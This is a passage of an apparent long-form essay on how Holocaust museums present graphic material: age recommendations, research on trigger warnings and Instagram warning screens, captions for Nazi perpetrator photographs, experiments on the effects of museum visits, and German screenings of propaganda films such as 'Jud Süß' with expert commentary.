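The US Holocaust Memorial Museum advises that its main exhibition in Washington is for visitors aged 11 or older (*Permanent Exhibition*, web page, October 2025). It gave the same advice in 2009, when the exhibition opened with images of death from the liberated camps (*The Holocaust*, archived web page). An eleven-year-old would have seen these images in the first few minutes of a visit that usually took two or three hours.

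The museum's advice to teachers, quoted by Mulder, suggests where the number comes from. It says that pupils in grade 6 (about age eleven) and above can empathise with individual witnesses and also try to understand the scale of events. Younger children can empathise with one person but often struggle to fit that person's story into a larger history. This is a good reason to expect an eleven-year-old to follow the exhibition, but parents can't infer from it how that child will react to film of corpses.

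There is little research on younger children. The education scholar Simone Schweber observed a Holocaust unit in a class of third graders, who are usually eight or nine. She found that the children who understood the subject became depressed, "albeit appropriately", and that those who didn't understand it knew they were missing something. Their teacher, who had won recognition for his work, thought that starting early gave children a foundation, so that the subject wasn't "dropped on them in high school". Schweber also points out that children hear about frightening events from each other, which a museum's age limit can't prevent. She tells of a child asking a third grader to "play Holocaust" in the playground.

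Guidebooks can also misstate a museum's recommended age. Frommer's guidebook entry *United States Holocaust Memorial Museum* advises against the main exhibition for "children 11 and under", although the museum would admit eleven-year-olds. The difference is only a year, but it shows how loosely people treat the number. The recommended age is only advice, and parents, who know their own child, can reasonably bring a younger child or keep an older one away. AI companies that want to check users' ages face a harder problem because they can't see who is typing.

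Some museums build separate exhibitions for children. One is *Daniel's Story* at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington. The museum's *Remember the Children* describes it as "explicit without being graphic" and recommends it from the age of eight. Visitors follow the diary of Daniel, a fictional German Jewish boy, from a comfortable home to a ghetto and then to Auschwitz. Children walk through recreated rooms and can touch things, and the museum advises families to allow half an hour. The exhibition tells children about persecution and the camps but leaves out the pictures that adults see upstairs.

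Other museums change the story for children as well as the pictures. Berger's New York Times report *In museums about horrors, children learn of the heroes* (December 2022) describes plans at the Museum of Jewish Heritage in Manhattan for an exhibition for children aged 9 to 12 about the rescue of Denmark's Jews. Ordinary Danes helped 7,200 of them escape to Sweden by boat. In Oklahoma City, the museum about the 1995 bombing discourages adults from taking younger children into a dark hall where they would hear a recording of the explosion. Its staff offer the children a programme on how investigators caught the bombers.

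Robin Gurwitch, a child psychologist who advised the Oklahoma City museum, told Berger that looking too explicitly at such events can overwhelm children and disturb their sleep, while stories of helpers give them some hope. Neither she nor the museums gave Berger any test results. The Danish story is also very unusual. Danes saved about 95 percent of their country's Jews, while the Nazis and their collaborators murdered about 90 percent of Poland's 3.3 million Jews. A child who learned only about Denmark would misunderstand what usually happened. *Daniel's Story* avoids this problem, but it exposes children to harder material.

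### Experiments on warnings

Warnings are cheaper than barriers. Mulder found warning signs both at the ticket desk and at the entrance to a room. Supporters hope that warnings will help visitors avoid material that would upset them, or prepare to see it.

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, tested these hopes by pooling 12 studies. In most of them, the researchers randomly assigned people to see a warning or not before a distressing text, picture or film. The results were discouraging. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* gives the number of studies behind each one:

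| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the material | 5 | Higher |
| Distress after the material | 9 | No difference |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | No reliable increase |
| Understanding a text | 3 | No difference |

The finding on avoidance is the least clear. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports that in one of the studies, people who could choose between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings. Bridgland calls this a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which marking something as off limits makes it more attractive.

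Warnings are mainly for people with painful memories, and the experiments did include them. Nearly all the measurements came from samples with trauma survivors, and several studies recruited only survivors.

The bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of data on children. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by three researchers who work on suicide prevention, points out that the participants were adults, mostly in Western countries. The analysis also covered only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with past experiences, and left out general ratings such as those for films. A recommended age of 11 is much more like a film rating than a trigger warning, and its purpose is to help a parent decide for a child. The 12 studies therefore don't show whether a museum's age advice works.

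The wording of a warning may matter. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports an experiment with 143 adults who watched a 12-minute film of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions, such as unwanted memories. A second group read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw a standard age restriction. For the next three days, all participants kept a diary of any involuntary memories of the film.

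Neither warning made people less anxious, but those who read the vague one had more unwanted memories than those who read the detailed one, and were less confident that they could cope with them. The group with only an age restriction had no such increase. The researchers suspect that people who read a vague warning expect a threat but don't know what it is, so they stay on the alert. Overall distress did not differ between the groups, which averaged fewer than fifty people each, so the result needs repeating. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), an abstract covering two studies, also concludes that a warning should specify the content and the likely reactions.

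Many museum signs are vague. "This exhibition contains disturbing images" could refer to anything from a yellow star to a pile of bodies. A notice beside a single panel can easily be more exact, for example "This photograph shows women and a child shortly before German and Latvian men shot them." Visitors can then learn the main fact before deciding whether to look at the picture.

### What Instagram's screens add

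Instagram's sensitive-content screen is the nearest thing to a turning panel that psychologists have studied. It blurs a picture and displays a warning over it until the user taps to see it. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022) reports two studies of these screens with Instagram users. In one, participants rated how likely they would be to uncover a blurred image. In the other, they could uncover a single image or click "next photo". Between 80 and 85 percent wanted to see the picture or chose to.

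*Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (Flinders University, 2023) found that people with more symptoms of depression or post-traumatic stress were no more likely than others to leave a warning screen in place. In the first study they were, if anything, keener to look. This casts doubt on the expectation that vulnerable visitors will protect themselves when given a choice.

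Curiosity about a single screened picture might wear off, so Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, gave people a series of them, mixed with pleasant and neutral pictures. Most people uncovered the first screened picture, and many kept going. *A nervous wait* (2023) gives figures for 263 of these participants, who browsed for five minutes. Just over half uncovered every screened picture they came to, and the average was about 71 percent.

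Most participants uncovered the picture, and the researchers conclude that the screens don't deter people. But 15 percent or more left it covered, and all of them would have seen it without a screen. In a school class of thirty, that would be four or five pupils. In the longer task, about 29 percent of the pictures stayed covered. Some participants may have skipped pictures out of boredom, and the studies can't show that the people who skipped them were the ones who most needed to. Even so, an opt-in display reduces how many people see something because seeing it takes an action, which a sign beside an uncovered photograph doesn't require.

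Opt-in displays may also have a drawback, because the warnings themselves may make people anxious. *A nervous wait* also describes an experiment in which 203 people spent five minutes looking at a feed that showed no unpleasant pictures. For about half of them, a third of the items were warning screens that they couldn't open. The other participants saw plain grey squares in the same places. Anxiety rose by about 0.4 of a standard deviation among the people who saw the warnings, a small to medium effect that left them "somewhat" anxious on average. It hardly changed in the other group.

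The researchers then tested whether this unease helped viewers. They showed 220 people twenty negative pictures, and half of the participants saw a warning screen before each one. Anxiety rose sharply and about equally in both groups. The evidence that the screens made no difference was weaker for general bad mood than for anxiety, but nothing in the results suggested that they reduced either.

In a 2025 study outside the laboratory, Bridgland and two colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a week-long diary of any trigger warnings they saw on social media.

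Nearly 90 percent of people who saw a warning looked at the content anyway, mostly out of curiosity, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025).

That figure is less conclusive than it sounds. Dolan (2025), in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, reports that fewer than half of the participants saw any warning that week. Of those who did, about 11 percent always avoided the content and over a third always looked. The rest, roughly half, must have looked at some things and skipped others; some avoided animal cruelty or depictions of death, for example. They may have been using the warnings sensibly, to avoid the few subjects they couldn't stand.

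### Distress after graphic images

Museums and archives that take these precautions assume that graphic pictures can harm the people who see them. In *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) review research on news coverage of attacks and wars, much of it their own. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, they surveyed 4,675 people in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States. Six or more hours of coverage a day in the week after the bombing predicted acute stress more strongly than having been at the scene. Six months later, people who had more often seen bloody images reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more trouble functioning, even after the researchers adjusted for total hours of coverage.

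Holman and colleagues state that such studies can't establish cause. People who are already afraid may seek out graphic images. In the team's survey about the Islamic State's 2014 beheading videos, Americans who had watched at least part of one reported more past exposure to violence and more fear of terrorism. In another of their studies, viewing coverage of one attack predicted distress, which in turn predicted heavier viewing after the next attack. The researchers accounted for earlier mental health problems and found the same link in people without any. Prior illness is therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern, but other differences between heavy and light viewers could still matter.

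Experiments could settle the question of cause, but most have used violent video games, which viewers know to be fiction. The few that used real pictures mostly involved small groups of students, and measured how unpleasant people found a picture rather than how distressed they felt.

In a larger experiment published since that review, *How Personality Shapes Emotional Reactions to Explicit, Implicit, and Positive Media Images*, Morse, Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2025) randomly assigned 826 Israeli Jews to look at three news photographs connected with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One group saw covered bodies or other pictures of the dead that Israeli news sites had published, another saw destruction without bodies, and a third saw scenes of rebuilding. Both sets of grim pictures left people feeling much worse than the pictures of rebuilding did. Because the assignment was random, the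 pictures must have caused the difference.

The photographs of destruction increased anger, anxiety and sadness more than the photographs of bodies did. With only three pictures of each kind, this may be due to the particular photographs, and the participants belonged to the society under attack. Still, curators who sort material by the amount of blood in it may misjudge how much it will upset visitors. Yad Vashem's picture of victims' clothes at Babi Yar may be more respectful to the dead than a picture of their bodies, but it may upset visitors just as much.

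Morse and colleagues measured feelings right after people saw the pictures, so their experiment can't show lasting harm. The evidence for lasting harm comes from the surveys, which can't establish what caused it. A museum can be confident that graphic photographs will upset many visitors for a while. We don't know whether one visit leaves an ordinary adult worse off months later, but it seems unlikely for most people.

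Holman and colleagues also found no rigorous evidence that graphic images make people more helpful to others. Museums that display them hoping to make visitors better citizens are therefore relying on an unproven benefit. The case for showing a photograph as historical evidence doesn't depend on this benefit.

### Museum visits, news feeds and respect for choice

Nobody in these studies was visiting a museum. Participants in the Instagram experiments were paid to look at uncaptioned stock photographs for a few minutes. A visitor to a Holocaust museum has chosen to come, knows roughly what the subject is, and sees each picture as part of a longer account. Someone who turns a panel out of curiosity about what happened at a killing site is doing what the museum hopes visitors will do, so a high rate of turning would not be a failure.

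People can also spend hours on news feeds every day, whereas a museum visit ends after a few hours. Feeds mix graphic material with holiday photos, and their algorithms supply more of whatever a user has clicked on. The events they show are often still going on, and viewers may fear for themselves or their families. But leaving a gallery is harder than scrolling past a post, especially for a pupil on a school trip. A fourteen-year-old may turn a panel because everyone else is watching, so a teacher who wants pupils to have a real choice has to make it easy to refuse.

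The main reply to the experiments is that warnings were never meant only to reduce distress. The British Psychological Society's article argues that many people find warnings useful for making an informed decision, and that giving them up would be a mistake. Bridgland doesn't want to ban them either. She uses them in her own classes, and tells students that the warnings won't change how they feel about the material.

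Interviews suggest that people like having warnings. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* cites interviews in which medical students saw them as a way of accommodating trauma, and interviews with only nine social media users, who were positive about them. The Mental Elf's reviewers have also heard from many young people who like warnings. The 2026 experiment on wording is weak support, because participants felt respected whether they had read a warning or seen only an age restriction.

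Liking warnings doesn't prove that they help, but respect for visitors is reason enough to give them. A restaurant tells customers that a dish contains pork even if most of them order it anyway, and nobody would judge the notice by whether it made them calmer. The Mental Elf notes that for some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia, seeing a picture of someone who has died, or hearing the person's name, can break a strongly held prohibition. The Haredi visitors who objected to photographs of naked victims at Yad Vashem similarly believed that looking was a sin. A warning lets such visitors keep to their obligations if it tells them what the picture shows and that there is another way through the gallery.

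## Captions, order and point of view

Visitors who decide to look at a photograph rely on the caption, and on what they have already seen and read in the exhibition, to work out what it shows. Perpetrator photographs need the most explanation, because someone on the killers' side chose the moment and the angle, and often wrote the first caption.

### Pictures made for a purpose

White and colleagues quote an order of 18 January 1940 to one German propaganda company, a military unit that produced pictures and reports of the war. The photographers had to plan each picture in advance and could make events happen by "giving stage directions", but they had to avoid pictures that looked posed. A viewer therefore can't tell from the look of such a photograph whether somebody arranged the scene.

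In May 1941 a photographer from another of these companies took a picture of people at a bar in the Warsaw ghetto, where the Germans had confined the city's Jews. The original caption described Jews celebrating in a night club. White and colleagues point students to two bulbs in the mirror behind the bar, presumably the photographer's own lamps. A magazine printed the picture alongside others, with a sarcastic line about "Jewish solidarity", so that readers would blame Jews for the suffering in the ghetto. A museum that captioned this picture "Night club, Warsaw ghetto, 1941" would repeat the propagandist's claim as fact.

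The camera also affected how people behaved. During the Nazi boycott of Jewish shops in April 1933, signs warned customers that someone would photograph them if they went in. People who look blank or turn away in a perpetrator photograph may be reacting to the photographer. If a museum enlarges such a picture and captions it with only a place and a year, visitors see helpless people as the photographer wanted them seen, and the museum repeats the humiliation for a new audience. A caption can't fully prevent this, but it can at least make visitors aware of the photographer.

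### The boy in the Warsaw ghetto

One of the best-known photographs of the Holocaust shows a few armed Germans driving a crowd of Jews into the street, including a small boy with his hands raised. White and colleagues report that American students who see it often blame the victims and ask why the Jews didn't fight back. This is a teacher's impression, not a survey finding, but it is easy to see why a teenager would ask that.

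The date and original caption show that the people in the street had not gone quietly. The SS took the picture in the spring of 1943, during an uprising in which Jews in the ghetto fought for almost a month, and the caption describes the people as taken "from the bunkers by force".

The picture's purpose explains its composition. It comes from a report by Jürgen Stroop, the SS general who commanded the destruction of the ghetto. The SS and police chief in Kraków had commissioned the report as a souvenir album for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. White and colleagues argue that the photographer framed the scene to suggest that a handful of Germans could overpower many Jews. More German soldiers stood outside the frame, and some were also taking photographs. Another picture in the report shows resistance fighters in a building under fire from a cannon, a weapon the SS would hardly have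 needed against passive victims.

The photographer was most likely Franz Konrad, an SS captain in charge of looting the ghetto's victims. Knowing this helps visitors see the picture as the work of a particular man with something to gain. The caption should include "most likely", because a museum that presents a probable name as certain makes a small error of the kind it is trying to correct.

Historians can also name the SS man holding the gun, Josef Blösche. They have never established for certain who the boy was. Even a very good caption will therefore name the killers and leave the child anonymous, unless the curators point out the gap. A full version might read:

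"Spring 1943: during the Warsaw ghetto uprising, SS men force Jews out of their hiding places. The SS officer Franz Konrad probably took this picture. His commander, Jürgen Stroop, put it in a report meant as a souvenir for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The man with the gun is Josef Blösche, also of the SS. We do not know for certain who the boy was."

White and colleagues would add that Poland executed Konrad and Stroop in 1952, and that the Nazis "did not win". The executions are documented, but they don't change what the photograph shows, and many perpetrators never stood trial. The SS destroyed the ghetto and murdered most of its people, so a caption that ended with the executions would be more comforting than the history. The handout also has students imagine the sounds and smells of the scene. That comes close to the simulations that the museum in Washington warns teachers against,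 and showing students the picture of the cannon seems a better way to give them context beyond the photograph.

### The Imperial War Museum's galleries

The sample caption is nearly 70 words long. The Imperial War Museum's Holocaust galleries contain about 4,000 photographs, according to Simone Gigliotti's scholarly review *The Holocaust Galleries, Imperial War Museum, London, permanent exhibition* (2025). Reading captions of that length for all of them would take about eighteen hours, so curators with that many pictures need some signals that visitors can take in at a glance.

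The Imperial War Museum in London uses one of these signals, a black border around photographs that Nazis took (The Times of Israel, *London's Imperial War Museum brings the Holocaust into the light*). Visitors who know what the border means can recognise a perpetrator's view before they read anything. But they can't learn from it who the photographer was or what he wanted. It could also confuse people who see the uncropped Sonderkommando photographs, which have black edges but were taken by Jewish prisoners.

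Size is another signal. The small photographs from the death camps are the same size as the original prints, but the curators enlarged many of the pictures of ordinary Jewish life. Gigliotti praises them for placing these pictures in visitors' path, where people can touch some of them, and for returning visitors to the everyday experiences of people "about whom we still know so little". It makes sense that the museum gives the family pictures more space, because people posing for a family photograph usually have some say in how they look, while the people in a perpetrator's photograph had none.

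The leading Nazis appear as life-size cut-outs at eye level, with an explanation of what each did. Bulgin, who heads the galleries, thought many visitors imagined a perpetrator as someone like Amon Göth, the sadistic camp commandant in the film *Schindler's List*. He finds it "far more terrifying" that relatively normal people committed the crimes. He says museums had given perpetrators little prominence because they were nervous about humanising them. The Museums Association reports that survivors and their relatives have become more willing to accept such figures in an exhibition.

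Gigliotti suspects that some visitors will dislike the cut-outs because they would rather explain the Nazis as pathological. A more serious problem is that the men she lists, Hitler, Göring, Himmler and Goebbels, ran a dictatorship, so visitors might conclude that a few leaders were to blame. Konrad, a petty thief before he joined the SS, would be a better example of Bulgin's point. Still, the museum also presents Jewish people as life-size figures, with their biographies, in the first room.

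The lighting is the most obvious change. In the museum's previous exhibition, which ran from 2000 to 2020, visitors followed a narrow, dark passage downwards. Bulgin objects that in a dark space the story seems to lead "inexorably in one direction", when people could have acted differently at many points. He also thinks darkness discourages questions, makes silence seem the only proper response, and suggests that the crimes happened in the shadows, long ago, though much of the killing took place in the open. The new rooms are bright, in muted blues and greens. The curators have removed sepia, and the present-day films of the killing sites include birdsong.

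These are sensible reasons, but neither Bulgin nor the reviewers cite any test of whether dark galleries make visitors more likely to think the Holocaust was inevitable. Ivor Perl, who survived Auschwitz and lost his parents and seven siblings, told The Times of Israel that the museum had worked tastefully and tactfully, but he also called the result "a nice and hygienic little thing" and wanted more about the gas chambers. His criticism is hard to dismiss, because Bulgin himself wants visitors to understand that the death camps were dirty and chaotic, which is hard to convey in a clean, well-lit room.

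Gigliotti is also less convinced by the galleries' half railway carriage, open on one side, as a way of evoking the deportees' confinement. A closed carriage would be more oppressive, but visitors might then believe they knew what deportation felt like. She also objects that survivors' testimony comes only at the end. Visitors who follow the route see the Nazis' photographs of Jewish victims well before they hear survivors describe the same events.

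### Life before persecution, people before numbers

London's galleries begin with hundreds of moving images of Jews in Europe before the war. Dutch Jews giggle on a North Sea beach, and others stand bored outside a synagogue in Greece or drink coffee in Bucharest. The guided tour at the Holocaust Museum Houston also starts with Jewish life before Hitler came to power. Curators choose this order because visitors who first see Jews as corpses may never think of them as anything else. It also shows visitors some of what the Nazis destroyed. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum also advises teachers to cover some of the achievements of 2,000 years of Jewish life in Europe, although visitors to its own main exhibition see the liberated camps first.

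Putting individuals before numbers follows from the same idea. The museum in Washington advises teachers to "translate statistics into people" by showing that the totals are made up of parents, grandparents and children. An earlier version of the handout by White and colleagues does this by cropping one photograph so that students see a single person, then a family, and finally the whole crowd. The photographer, Mendel Grossman, was a Jew who worked in the Łódź ghetto's statistical department and photographed the deportations to the Chełmno death camp in 1942. Grossman, who died on a death march in 1945, was recording his own community, so the teacher doesn't need to correct for a perpetrator's view.

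Some experimental evidence is available on whether to present individual stories or numbers, and it doesn't clearly favour either. In *Confronting the past in a polarized present* (2025), a survey experiment with 2,198 people, Firestone, Ditlmann and Turkoglu tested three ways of presenting the Holocaust: an individual victim's story, the extent of the atrocities, and efforts at symbolic justice. All three made people more willing to commemorate the Holocaust and oppose antisemitism, and improved their attitudes to minorities. The individual story worked particularly well on supporters of the far right. The extent of the atrocities or the efforts at justice had more effect on what everyone else intended to do.

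A museum that introduces people first and gives the numbers later might therefore reach both groups. But each participant read only one version, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters. The researchers also measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

### Precise words and unbalanced records

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's guidelines also cover the wording of captions and lessons. They warn against generalisations such as "all concentration camps were killing centers" and "all Germans were collaborators", and recommend qualifiers such as "sometimes" and "usually". They also advise teachers to help students distinguish guilt from responsibility, and armed resistance from spiritual resistance, such as keeping up religious traditions in a ghetto. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA, 2021) gives "camp" as its example of an imprecise word,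 because people use it for many different kinds of site. A caption that calls Bergen-Belsen, where most victims died of hunger and disease, a "death camp" puts it in the same category as Treblinka, where the Nazis gassed most people within hours of their arrival.

A caption's grammar also affects whether readers learn who was responsible. "2,750 Jews were shot at Šķēde" is true but omits the killers. "German SS men and police, with local collaborators, shot 2,750 Jews" identifies them in a few more words.

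The guidelines recommend using survivors' testimony partly because most documents about the Holocaust come from the perpetrators. For example, SS photographs show Hungarian Jews arriving at Auschwitz in 1944 in scenes that White and colleagues describe as looking orderly, almost routine. At his trial in 2015, the former SS sergeant Oskar Gröning also called the process "very orderly and not as strenuous". But Eva Kor, who arrived as a ten-year-old with her twin sister, recalled yelling, crying, pushing and barking dogs, and her mother's outstretched arms as someone pulled her away.

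The photographers and Gröning may have recorded accurately how the selections looked to the guards, who had designed the process to deceive people until the last moment. Kor described what it was like for a child losing her family. It would be wrong to treat these accounts as two equally good opinions about whether the selections were calm. A museum that displayed only the photographs would leave visitors with the guards' version.

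Balance also matters in presenting rescuers. They are good role models, but the guidelines warn that only a small fraction of non-Jews under Nazi occupation helped to rescue Jews, so putting too much emphasis on rescuers makes the history inaccurate. They also say that focusing on the worst of human nature can make students cynical. The Houston museum has to manage both risks. Students on its tour enter a railcar of the type that carried Jews to their deaths, and also see a boat that took Danish Jews to safety. Guides stress that people could choose to be perpetrators, bystanders, rescuers or "upstanders" (people who stand up for victims).

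Feedback from the museum's visitors suggests that simple messages can override careful ones. One sixth-grader wrote that everyone who "simply stood by" was as much a perpetrator as Hitler. The student had taken in the message about bystanders but lost the distinction between guilt and responsibility. An eighth-grader wrote that on the tour "it's like you're living the Holocaust", which is the impression the guidelines try to prevent.

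### Experiments on museum visits

Comments like these can't show whether a visit changes anyone. *Never Again* (Bowen and Kisida, 2019) reports a randomised study of 865 pupils from 15 schools, all of whom toured the Houston museum. Nearly half the pupils were in eighth grade (about age 13). In each group, either the pupils with birthdays on odd dates or those with birthdays on even dates answered the main survey about a week before the visit, and the rest answered it about a week after. Each pupil took the survey only once, so having seen the questions before couldn't affect their answers.

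| Measure | Before the visit | After the visit | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the history | 56.6% | 63.5% | Yes |
| Preference for civil liberties over order | 67.7% | 71.2% | Yes |
| Religious tolerance (0 to 3) | 2.41 | 2.33 | Yes, lower |
| Readiness to stand up for victims (0 to 3) | 2.16 | 2.14 | No |
| Empathy (0 to 3) | 2.32 | 2.27 | No |
| Donation to a human rights charity, out of $5 | $1.97 | $1.96 | No |

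The pupils learned some history and became slightly more protective of civil liberties. Surprisingly, their religious tolerance fell by a small amount. Bowen and Kisida explain that most pupils in both groups gave tolerant answers, and that the groups differed largely in whether pupils agreed or agreed strongly.

In Houston, pupils who had been on the tour were no readier to intervene than those who were about to go. This result is more awkward for the museum, because being "upstanders" is the tour's main message. One twelfth-grader had nonetheless written in the museum's feedback, "I will be a bystander no more." Visitors to the Illinois Holocaust Museum also told interviewers that they felt motivated to address injustice, The Jerusalem Post reports.

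Children of college-educated parents became more supportive of civil liberties and did not become less tolerant. The fall in tolerance was concentrated among children of less educated parents, and Bowen and Kisida suggest that pupils need some background knowledge to get the intended lessons from a visit. They found the fall among middle-school pupils but not high-school pupils, although the estimate for high-school pupils was also negative and too imprecise to distinguish from the middle-school estimate. The study therefore does not support a particular minimum age, and the researchers could not follow the pupils for longer than a few weeks.

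*Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?* (Balcells, Palanza and Voytas, 2020) reports a similar experiment at the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago, Chile. The museum commemorates the victims of Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship (1973–1990), which still has admirers. The researchers randomly assigned 502 university students who had never been to the museum to either an hour's visit or a comparison group that only answered surveys. About half turned up, without knowing which group they were in.

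Students who visited were more satisfied with democracy and less willing to support a military government. Acceptance of military rule fell most among right-wing students, even though they were more likely to find the museum biased. Visitors also trusted the church more, and the museum has a large display about the help that Catholic groups gave to victims. Balcells and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that what the museum emphasises affects people's opinions.

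The researchers described the museum as "quite graphic" and thought it might make students want harsher punishment. Instead, visitors became more willing to pardon the perpetrators and to compensate victims. Most of the changes were in the same direction in later surveys, but many were no longer statistically significant after a week, and only 131 students answered the final survey, at six months.

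Visitors also felt more frightened, tense, guilty, disgusted and inspired than the comparison group. Only 13 percent said the information was new to them. Balcells and colleagues therefore think emotion may explain much of the change in attitudes, though they acknowledge they couldn't test this directly. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, use the Santiago study to show why this inference is unsafe. Suppose a visit upsets half the students without changing their politics, while the other half stay calm and change their minds because of the arguments. On average, the visitors would be more upset and more supportive of democracy, even though being upset had changed nobody's mind.

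A study in Northern Ireland gives another reason for doubt. Balcells and Voytas sent students to the Ulster Museum's exhibition on the Troubles, the conflict that killed about 3,500 people from the late 1960s to 1998. They also showed material from the exhibition to randomly chosen survey respondents. Georgetown University (2023) reports that people felt strong emotions but did not significantly change their views of past violence or how to deal with it. By contrast, *Do Transitional Justice Museums Change Minds?* (Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, 2026) reports that visits to the museum in Washington increased support for democracy and empathy towards Jewish people, with some effects lasting at least a month. Balcells thinks that museums have the least influence in divided societies, where reconciliation is most needed. If so, making visitors feel more horror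 would probably not have helped much in Belfast.

Neither the Houston nor the Santiago experiment isolates the effect of graphic content or framing. Both compared a whole visit with no visit, and the Houston pupils had also had one or two extra lessons before the later survey. To find out what the graphic pictures contribute, researchers would have to randomly assign visitors to two versions of the same gallery. The London museum could do this by locking its turning panels on alternate days. Captions would be even easier to test. Researchers could show the Warsaw photograph to some school classes with only a place and a date, and to others with a full caption, then ask the pupils a week later whether the Jews in the ghetto had fought back.

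## Showing propaganda with commentary

A caption can tell visitors who took a photograph and why. This is harder to do for a feature film, because its makers had an hour and a half to win the audience over. The best-known example is *Jud Süß*, which Veit Harlan directed in 1940 under the supervision of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. It is based on the life of Joseph Süß Oppenheimer, the Jewish financial adviser to an 18th-century duke of Württemberg in south-west Germany. People blamed Oppenheimer for all the duchy's problems, and the authorities executed him in 1738, after the duke's death. Harlan portrayed him as greedy, deceitful and dangerous. An estimated 20 million people saw the film, according to *Anti-Semitism project*, a City of Wiesbaden press release about screenings for schools.

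Atrocity images mostly risk distressing viewers or demeaning the people in them. Someone watching *Jud Süß* may feel no distress. Harlan staged it as entertainment, and a viewer who enjoys it and comes to despise Oppenheimer has reacted as Goebbels hoped. A content warning doesn't help much, because it prepares people to be upset rather than to resist an argument. A museum can print a photograph of a mass grave small and still show evidence of a crime, but any faithful copy of *Jud Süß* makes the same case against Jews, however small the picture. A museum can't show how such a film persuades people without letting it persuade them to some extent.

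German institutions have mostly dealt with propaganda by adding commentary. An expert speaks before and after film screenings, and historians have put their notes on the same page as Hitler's text in *Mein Kampf*.

### Germany's reserved films

In June 1945 the Allies decided to examine all existing German films before anyone could show them again. That September, film officers from the British, French and Soviet military governments agreed on what to prohibit, according to the *Catalogue of Criteria for Banned National-Socialist Films*. Their criteria covered films that glorified Nazism, racial segregation or the German army, and films that portrayed the Allied peoples or their leaders negatively. A film could also be banned regardless of what it showed, because its story came from a book by a prominent Nazi or because its director faced prosecution as an active supporter of the regime.

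Each military government interpreted the criteria for its own zone, so the lists differed. Hoppe's history of the banned films, *Von Kanonen und Spatzen*, counts 540 titles on at least one list, though no single list had more than 385. The West German film industry's rating body, the FSK, adopted the Allied criteria and released many of the films over the following decades, sometimes after cuts. From 1979, video cassettes made old films profitable again, so distributors submitted many more of the banned titles for release. A public debate followed, and in 1996 the FSK reversed some of its decisions.

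Forty-four Nazi-era feature films are still on the list of *Vorbehaltsfilme*, or reserved films, according to the Institute for Contemporary History's *Feature film under National Socialism*. Organisers may show them only under certain conditions. The Friedrich Wilhelm Murnau Foundation in Wiesbaden, which preserves a large part of Germany's film heritage, decides who can screen them, and its board reviews the list. Anne Siegmayer, who was responsible for these films at the foundation, said in Kürten's interview *How Germany deals with Nazi propaganda films today* (2017) that, as far as she knew, nobody had ever added a film to it. The foundation can control only films whose rights it owns, and it doesn't own the rights to *The Eternal Jew*, a 1940 antisemitic film that its makers presented as a documentary.

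*Zum Umgang mit NS-Filmen*, from Germany's national film funding agency (FFA), sets out the conditions on which the country's public film funders agree. An expert has to introduce the film, and the organisers have to offer a guided discussion afterwards, which the audience need not attend. Both conditions also apply to closed screenings for schools. Anyone planning an annotated DVD or a television broadcast with commentary must explain in a special application how the commentary will work.

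The funders think archives should keep these films and digitise them for research and teaching, even though the law would bar public money for a new film with such content. The FFA's *Digitalisierung Filmerbe 2025* (2025) lists a grant of about €48,000 to the foundation for *Die Rothschilds*, another antisemitic film of 1940. An archive can therefore restore a film to very good condition even if its owner won't release it without a speaker.

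### A school screening of "Jud Süß"

In the summer of 2026, the foundation, Wiesbaden's media centre and two other organisations offered the city's schools six afternoon screenings of *Jud Süß*. Each programme starts with a short introduction to Nazi film policy and Goebbels's strategy. Pupils then watch the whole film, with optional observation tasks. Afterwards they can ask questions and say what they thought of it.

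Schools in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia can book a similar event. The Institut für Kino und Filmkultur's *Von Hass und Hetze der Nazis* describes it as suitable for pupils from year 10, when most are 15 or 16. A speaker explains how the film came to be made and what was happening at the time. After the film, the speaker analyses it, including its cinematic techniques, and leads a discussion. The event takes about three hours, so pupils spend roughly as long on the commentary as on the film. The institute also wants teachers to prepare the class and return to the subject later.

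The introduction tells pupils what Goebbels wanted before the film can affect them. An observation task gives them something to do besides following the story, which should make it harder to get swept along. The speaker can find out what pupils have understood only in the discussion, which comes last, when time is short. In 2011 a class from a Franco-German secondary school saw the film after a brief presentation about the actors and the plot. The organisers had to break off the discussion for lack of time, and the pupils continued it at school (DFG-LFA's *Besuch des Kinoseminars zum NS-Propagandafilm Jud Süss* (2011)).

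Different films also need different commentary. LZT's *Vorbehaltsfilme im Unterricht* (2023), the programme for a teachers' training afternoon in Weimar, pairs *Hitlerjunge Quex* with the seduction of young people, *Ich klage an* with euthanasia and *Kolberg* with the regime's late-war appeals to hold out. A speaker who explained only antisemitic stereotypes would leave an audience badly prepared for *Ich klage an*. The teachers in Weimar were to analyse extracts from *Jud Süß* together. A teacher can stop an extract to explain a shot, which is hard to do in a cinema. But pupils who see only extracts may wonder how anyone was persuaded by the film, because they haven't spent an hour and a half with its characters.

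### Films that anyone can find online

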